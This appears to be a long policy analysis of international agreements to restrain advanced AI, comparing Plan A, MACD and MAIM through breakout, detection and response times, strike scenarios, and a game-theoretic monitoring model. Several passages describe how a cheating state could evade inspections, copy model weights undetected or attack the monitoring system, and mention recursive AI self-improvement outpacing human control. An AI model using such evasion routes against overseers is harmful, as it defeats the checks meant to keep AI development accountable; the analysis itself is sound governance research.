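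Destroying between half and 90 per cent of a country's chips has surprisingly little effect, because so many new ones are on the way. As a simplified example, suppose the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, the rate implied by AI 2027's forecast, and a strike destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the chip factories intact. The country regains its old total in about nine months. After two years it has 83 per cent of the chips it would have had without the attack, which puts its stock less than three months behind schedule.

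Bombing the leading chip and packaging plants works much better if it happens early. There are at most about ten of them, and in the model the longest delay from attacking them is nearly ten times the delay from attacking data centres alone. But by the time anyone has strong evidence that superintelligence is close, most of the chips needed to build it are already installed. Attacking both the plants and the data centres keeps the delay useful for longer. The most effective campaign destroys 90 per cent of the existing chips and then 90 per cent of the new ones every month, indefinitely.

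If the attack comes in the last year before a country would have built superintelligence, no version of it delays that country by more than three years. The attacker would need to hit several dozen targets, many with more than one building or power connection, on the territory of a nuclear power. China would find this harder than the United States would, since it would have more sites to hit and less ability to strike at long range, and its own AI industry depends on imported Nvidia chips.

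The defender can win back much of the lost time by pooling the chips that survive. In the model, the government gives 90 per cent of them to its leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. Suppose that company had a quarter of the country's chips before the attack (an invented share) and used 63 per cent of them for development, as the model assumes. Its development work then used about 16 per cent of the national total. If a strike destroys 80 per cent of the country's chips, pooling gives the company 18 per cent of the old total, slightly more than it used before. If the strike destroys 90 per cent, the company gets 9 per cent, a real loss but a much smaller one than the country's. Pooling almost cancels the effect of even the combined attack on plants and data centres, and a blockade of Taiwan could leave the leading American laboratory with more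 computing power than before.

These results depend on forecasts of chip supply and on a theory of how fast AI can improve itself, and either could be badly wrong. The model also assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate while under attack. Private investors probably wouldn't fund this, so the government would have to. The finding that strikes delay a determined state without stopping it is therefore more reliable than the three-year figure.

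### Too slow, or unwilling

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's critique, doubts that the response under MACD would come quickly enough, or at all. If progress after a collapsed pause is as fast as he fears, a delay of days could be fatal. He suggests banning each country's forces from the countries that host its data centres, which would make it harder for a cheat to defend its sites. A third AI power would complicate enforcement. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country alone could then stop Europe, and China and Europe might cheat together.

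A rival could gain time by acting on an earlier violation. MIRI argues that the latest a rival could possibly wait is until AI systems are doing AI research by themselves. An agreement that forbids unapproved chip factories or large clusters gives the rival a violation to act on months or years sooner, but it also means forgoing some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Davidson worries more about whether leaders would act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of losing everything keeps each side from attacking. Under MACD the same fear could keep a country from enforcing the deal, because destroying the cheat's data centres means losing its own. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the rival would also have to destroy its chip factories and, by the later years of the scenario, the robots that could build new ones. Davidson thinks this would destroy most of the physical economy on both sides. He points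 out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying whole industries would be far greater. New presidents may also care less about the danger than those who signed the deal.

Advance commitments could help with both problems. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments work out the most likely violations and their responses before signing. The negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty thought an illegal early-warning radar very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see it, but the Soviet Union built one. A published list of responses would give leaders a starting point for their discussions, though it would not bind them, as Reagan's "essential prerequisite" shows. Starting with small steps might be more convincing, since a government that has carried out a minor threat is easier to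 believe when it makes a major one.

"Continue" messages offer a stronger kind of commitment because they change what happens when leaders can't agree. If the planned response is bombing, the cheat can carry on while leaders argue. With messages, the agreement could require both governments to approve each renewal after a serious alarm, so the chips would stay off until they did. The hypothetical rival could still argue for 25 days, but the suspect machines would be idle after the first day. A false alarm would hurt everyone who uses those chips, however, and companies would press both governments to set the threshold so high that the alarm hardly ever went off.

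Davidson goes much further. As computing power builds up, he would consider letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the delay and the temptation to back down, but there would be no person in the process who might notice a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, which investigators later blamed on sunlight reflecting off clouds.

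Today's monitoring methods make far too many errors to be trusted to trigger attacks automatically. The power meter that Kimpson and his colleagues tested, used once a day at 100 sites with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, would set off about 36 needless attacks a year. Requiring a second sensor with the same error rate to agree would cut that to one every 27 years, but only if the two never failed for the same reason. A shared software fault could trip both, and so could a hacker who wanted the two countries to destroy each other's data centres. A country that was cheating would instead want to stop the system from detecting it, and might assign millions of AI workers to finding a way. A safer compromise would be to automate only the withholding of messages, which the governments can reverse, and leave any decision to bomb to people.

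## Whether rivals could act in time

A state that has to dig its own underground halls gives its rival most of a year to notice and act. If the state has already finished the halls legally, the rival may have only about two weeks left once inspectors discover that chips are missing.

### The timing test, route by route

An agreement can hold if detection time plus response time is shorter than breakout time. The table applies this test to a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A seven-day response allows six days of debate, as in the Cuban missile crisis, and one day for "continue" messages to lapse or for forces already in position to strike. A 180-day response is about as long as Israel took to act against the Syrian reactor. "Days left" is the shortest breakout minus the latest detection in each row's range. For the unprepared small sites, both times start on the day chips begin to leave,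 because the rival notices only after that (26 minus 7).

| Route | Breakout, days | Detection, days | Response, days | Days left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing factory, unprepared | 126–215 | 30–90 | 7–180 | 36 | Only a quick response is sure to be in time |
| Existing factory, prepared | 23–65 | 1–7 | 7–180 | 16 | Only a quick response is in time |
| New underground halls, unprepared | 330–510 | 90–120 | 7–180 | 210 | Even a slow response is in time |
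| Existing mine, unprepared | 150–240 | 90 or more | 7–180 | 60 at most | Only a quick response, after early detection |
| Underground site, prepared | 23–65 | 1–7 | 7–180 | 16 | Only a quick response is in time |
| 49 small sites, unprepared | 129–225 | 104–157 | 7–180 | 19 | Only a quick response is in time |
| 49 small sites, prepared | 26–75 | 1–7 | 7–180 | 19 | Only a quick response is in time |
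| Reserve chips already in a prepared hall | About 14 | 30–90 | 7–180 | None | Too late |
| Copying the weights, unprepared | Up to 2 | Perhaps never | No response recalls a copy | None | Too late |
| Copying the weights, backup already elsewhere | 0 | Perhaps never | No response recalls a copy | None | Too late |
| Forbidden training on declared chips in Plan A's 2033 | About 14 | 1–30 | 7–180 | 13 with daily checks | Too late with monthly visits |

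The breakout times combine installation rates inferred from real sites with guesses about crews and cooling. The detection times are guesses, except for the 1–7 day figure, which assumes that inspectors count the racks at declared sites every week. The response times come from history, but the response to the Krasnoyarsk radar took six years, and one that slow would come too late in every row.

A rival has less margin against new halls than the result suggests, because by day 90 to 120 it has only about an even chance of having found the work. If it needs six months to respond, it must find the site by day 150 to beat the fastest dig. At a 5 per cent chance of detection each week, its chance of doing so is about two in three. A faster decision helps even against this slowest route, because a one-week response would give the rival until day 323 to find the site and raise its chance to about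 91 per cent.

For a prepared site, whether rivals could act in time depends almost entirely on the weekly count. Without it, detection might take 30 to 90 days, and the state could finish the move in 23 to 65 days. For the small sites, satellites would probably miss the work of fitting out 49 three-megawatt buildings, so unless someone discloses it, rivals would be alerted only when chips start to leave, whether or not the state prepared in advance.

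A state with reserve chips wouldn't have to take any from a declared site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of the country's computing power. Many of those chips are presumably used for ordinary commercial work, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this could wreck a deal both sides wanted, because China couldn't prove that the missing chips weren't in a secret project.

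In every case, rivals would be too slow to stop a state from copying the model weights, but a state that needs a better model still has to get enough chips out by one of the other routes.

### What it costs to be in time

These times change while an agreement lasts. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out one such change in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). The model covers a pause on research, not the hardening of sites. One side cheats by secretly resuming research, and the other responds by resuming its own.

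A leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their models but keep installing chips. A follower that cheats advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning methods it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

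where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. If diffusion contributes four times as much as research, catching up takes about twice the original lag. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, a six-month lag takes 12 months to close. Both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured either.

Gan defines the response window, the time available to detect cheating, as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the leader can restart at once, the window at the start of the pause is the full 12 months. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause. In the model, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so a follower that waits a year before cheating works twice as fast. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of pause and 5.74 after two, although the visible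 gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed. A rule that inspectors must catch cheating within ten months would be adequate at the start, but a year later the follower could catch up before that deadline.

The next step is the monitoring needed to deter cheating. If inspections produce findings at a rate of m a month, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives successful cheating a value of 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances 0.6. These payoffs are invented. A cheat who is caught ends up in the race, so cheating doesn't pay if

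3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence takes 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That is very light monitoring, and at this threshold cheating still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. It deters only because a cheat stands to gain 0.7 and lose 1.5.

Each country will pay no more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Monitoring costs 27 for each finding per month (also an invented number), so a country will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, deterring cheating costs more than a country gains from the agreement.

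| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Findings a month needed | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date on which rivals could act in time. If the leader needs two months to restart, that last date is month 10.9 instead.

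Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so at these costs no agreement works even on the first day. If the two are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, and whether an agreement works depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. No agreement works if six months is enough, but if it takes 12 months, the agreement works until month 12.4.

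The leader's threat to resume racing also has to be believable. When Gan replaces the invented risks with the AI Futures Project's estimates, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so under those assumptions the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

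The dates deserve little weight because they depend on the payoffs and on treating the leader's position as lost once the follower passes the leader's paused models. In the same model, a follower that cheats unopposed throughout a 36-month pause does pass them, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it depends only on computing power growing and the follower being able to use it.

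A government that wants to stop cheating, rather than just make it unattractive, would find this less reassuring. Even at the start, the most monitoring either side would pay for leaves a cheat with a 51 per cent chance of success. A country that expects to be conquered if it loses would surely want better odds, and to justify paying for more monitoring it would have to value the agreement far more than the countries in Gan's model do.

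### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson makes a related argument in Forethought's critique of Plan A, which is that computing power keeps growing while the deal holds back software. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then uses dry tinder, representing computing power, to build structures for studying the fire.

He assumes that each tenfold increase in chips makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, and that there will be two such increases by 2033 and four by 2040. An explosion would then be 25 times faster in 2033 (5² = 25) and about 600 times faster in 2040 (5⁴ = 625). One that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

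In 2033 a rival that checked daily and took a week to respond would need eight of the fourteen days. By 2040 the explosion would be over before the rival's leaders had finished their first meeting, and a "continue" message valid for a day would expire only after the explosion. Davidson also expects more companies and countries to have enough chips to try to start one. Each would know that another might finish within days, so it might decide to go first.

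The numbers depend heavily on how much chips alone can speed up research. If four times the computing power doubles the speed, as Gan assumes, research would run ten times faster in 2033, shrinking the year to five weeks, and a hundred times faster in 2040, shrinking it to just under four days. A reader of Forethought's post objected that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take a fixed time however many chips a project has. If such steps made up a tenth of the year (an invented share), the explosion would take at least 37 days even in 2040, and a quick response would still be in time.

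The danger from the tinder also depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up makes little difference. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented the explosion, the deal could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo agrees that the concern is real. He responds first that the new chips can be destroyed if the deal fails, whereas a new algorithm can't be undiscovered. He also thinks bigger models of a familiar kind are only slightly more dangerous, while new designs may break the methods that keep AI systems under control. Spare chips can also make up for efficiency lost to safety measures. If the only reliable way to control a system made it ten times less efficient, a country with ten times the chips could accept that,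 while one that had stopped building would slow down tenfold.

He says that even if leaders lost their nerve and destroyed nothing, the world would still have had several slower years to prepare. That is a fair comparison with an unrestrained race, but it doesn't answer Davidson, who compares Plan A with a different deal.

That deal would do the reverse of Plan A. It would ban new data centres and chip factories but let software improve slowly, so a cheater would first have to build extra computing power. Davidson adds that governments could later switch from his plan to Kokotajlo's by building more, but would find it very hard to switch the other way because they would have to demolish valuable data centres. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's plan a reasonable alternative.

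Davidson admits that his plan has drawbacks. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and better methods let a hidden project shrink below the size that satellites can reliably find. His plan would slow a breakout on the exposed machines but make one at a hidden site easier, so it suits a rival that worries more about the exposed machines.

### The argument over MAIM

MAIM has no agreed pause, only the threat of sabotage, but its defenders and critics are arguing about the same three times.

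Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on a long breakout. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, and they say most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence. If it takes 180 days and the rival detects it in 30 to 90, the rival has 90 to 150 days to respond. That is plenty of time for a government that moves as fast as Kennedy's did, but not for one that takes six months. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because a rival's early, milder attacks would slow the project and show that worse would follow.

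Their timing assumption is weakest in a world like Plan A's. If research ran 25 times faster, the same 180 days of progress would take about a week.

In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis thinks a recursion could be too fast from the start for rivals to catch. Ordinary AI programming turns into automated research by small steps, so a state could reach a recursion without taking any single step that would justify an attack. He also finds MAIM circular, because its proponents expect the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors, but a rival would need that access to know when to carry out the threat. He would rather ban large clusters or advanced chip factories, which take months or years to build. His proposal therefore depends on construction staying slow and visible, and on dangerous projects still needing large amounts of hardware.

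Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if a recursion proves too fast, states can use MAIM's inspections to enforce earlier limits. The dispute is then less about timing than about whether anyone would agree to the inspections.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that detection is the weak point of deterrence. He points out that data centres and chips are easy to watch but new algorithms aren't. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it apparently surprised senior American officials even though the company was well known. Arnold assumes that progress comes in bursts, which may be over before intelligence agencies understand what they have seen. A government that fears missing the next burst may attack on poor evidence, and its rival, knowing this, may attack first. His objection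 is much weaker if progress is steadier or if research logs are open to inspection.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that rivals may not respond in time even if AI progress is slow. They note that the United States and China have stayed about six months apart, and that neither may ever pull far ahead. If AI improves gradually, leaders may never agree that a line has been crossed, and most people still regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. An attacker might also fear nuclear retaliation, since American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The argument assumes that the danger stays ambiguous for longer than the rival can safely wait.

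A defender of MAIM answered in the comments that if the gap between rivals stays small, nobody has much reason to attack, but if research suddenly speeds up, even a short lead can become a large advantage in power. The same commenter suggested that stealing a rival's weights is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft might also be quicker and less dangerous than a strike, but it would leave two countries with a model that one of them had thought too dangerous to allow.

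On balance, the critics have the better case against relying on MAIM alone. It requires a long breakout time, early detection and a prompt decision, so it fails if critics are right about any one of these. An agreement with inspections would improve detection and perhaps speed up the decision, but it wouldn't slow recursive AI self-improvement.

### Measures that change the balance

Most ways to gain time are familiar from arms control or the design of Plan A. Each has drawbacks, and some undo the gains from others.

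| Measure | Effect on the times | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count racks weekly at declared sites | Cuts detection of a chip move from months to a week | Constant access for foreign inspectors |
| Publish research logs as they are written | Cuts detection of forbidden training from up to a month to about a day | Companies lose their trade secrets |
| Cap power to underground sites | Keeps the breakout in the two-site example near 415 days, even if the halls are dug | Inspectors must also check smelters, dams and other large users nearby |
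| Keep chips off after a serious alarm until both governments agree | Takes the leaders' argument out of the response time | False alarms shut down paying customers |
| Ban large clusters or chip factories | Gives the rival months or years more to act | Everyone gives up some benefits of advanced AI |
| Stop building data centres | Keeps an intelligence explosion on exposed machines from getting faster with new chips | Less computing power for safety work and the economy |

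In Gan's model, each month the leader saves in restarting keeps the agreement workable for about four months longer. To restart faster, the leader has to keep a research programme ready to race, which may alarm its rival. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 31.8. Making both countries do the same safety research, and checking that they do, would instead move it to month 25.5, because restraint becomes safer and so more valuable. This measure helps even if it raises the cost of monitoring by up to 27 per cent.

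A shorter pause needs less monitoring, because if it ends before a cheating follower can catch up, the leader restarts while still ahead. The first pause could last just under 12 months and still meet this condition, but a second one straight after it could last only about eight and a half months, since both sides would have more chips by then. Short pauses also leave less time for safety research. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 27 per cent after a 12-month mutual pause and 7 per cent after a 24-month one. These figures rest on the generous assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries.

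Openness can work against the leader, because published logs that expose a cheat quickly also teach the follower the leader's methods. Gan finds that halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so faster diffusion would presumably shorten it. Plan A accepts this drawback because one of its goals is for several countries to have similar AI. Yet in Gan's model, closely matched rivals have the least time to respond. Davidson worries instead that if a deal failed, China would be much closer to the United States in AI than it was before the deal.

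A cheating state could also attack the monitoring system. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to look for weaknesses in it, though he concedes that its defenders need to look for the same weaknesses.

Placing data centres within a rival's reach lets the rival respond faster, but other countries must be willing to host them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes one critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz doubts that this would be a hard part of the plan if the hosts were paid well. Kokotajlo expects poorer countries such as Mongolia to want the sites for the bargaining power as well as the income, because a host could seize or destroy the machines. Both rivals would then have to watch the host as well as each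 other.
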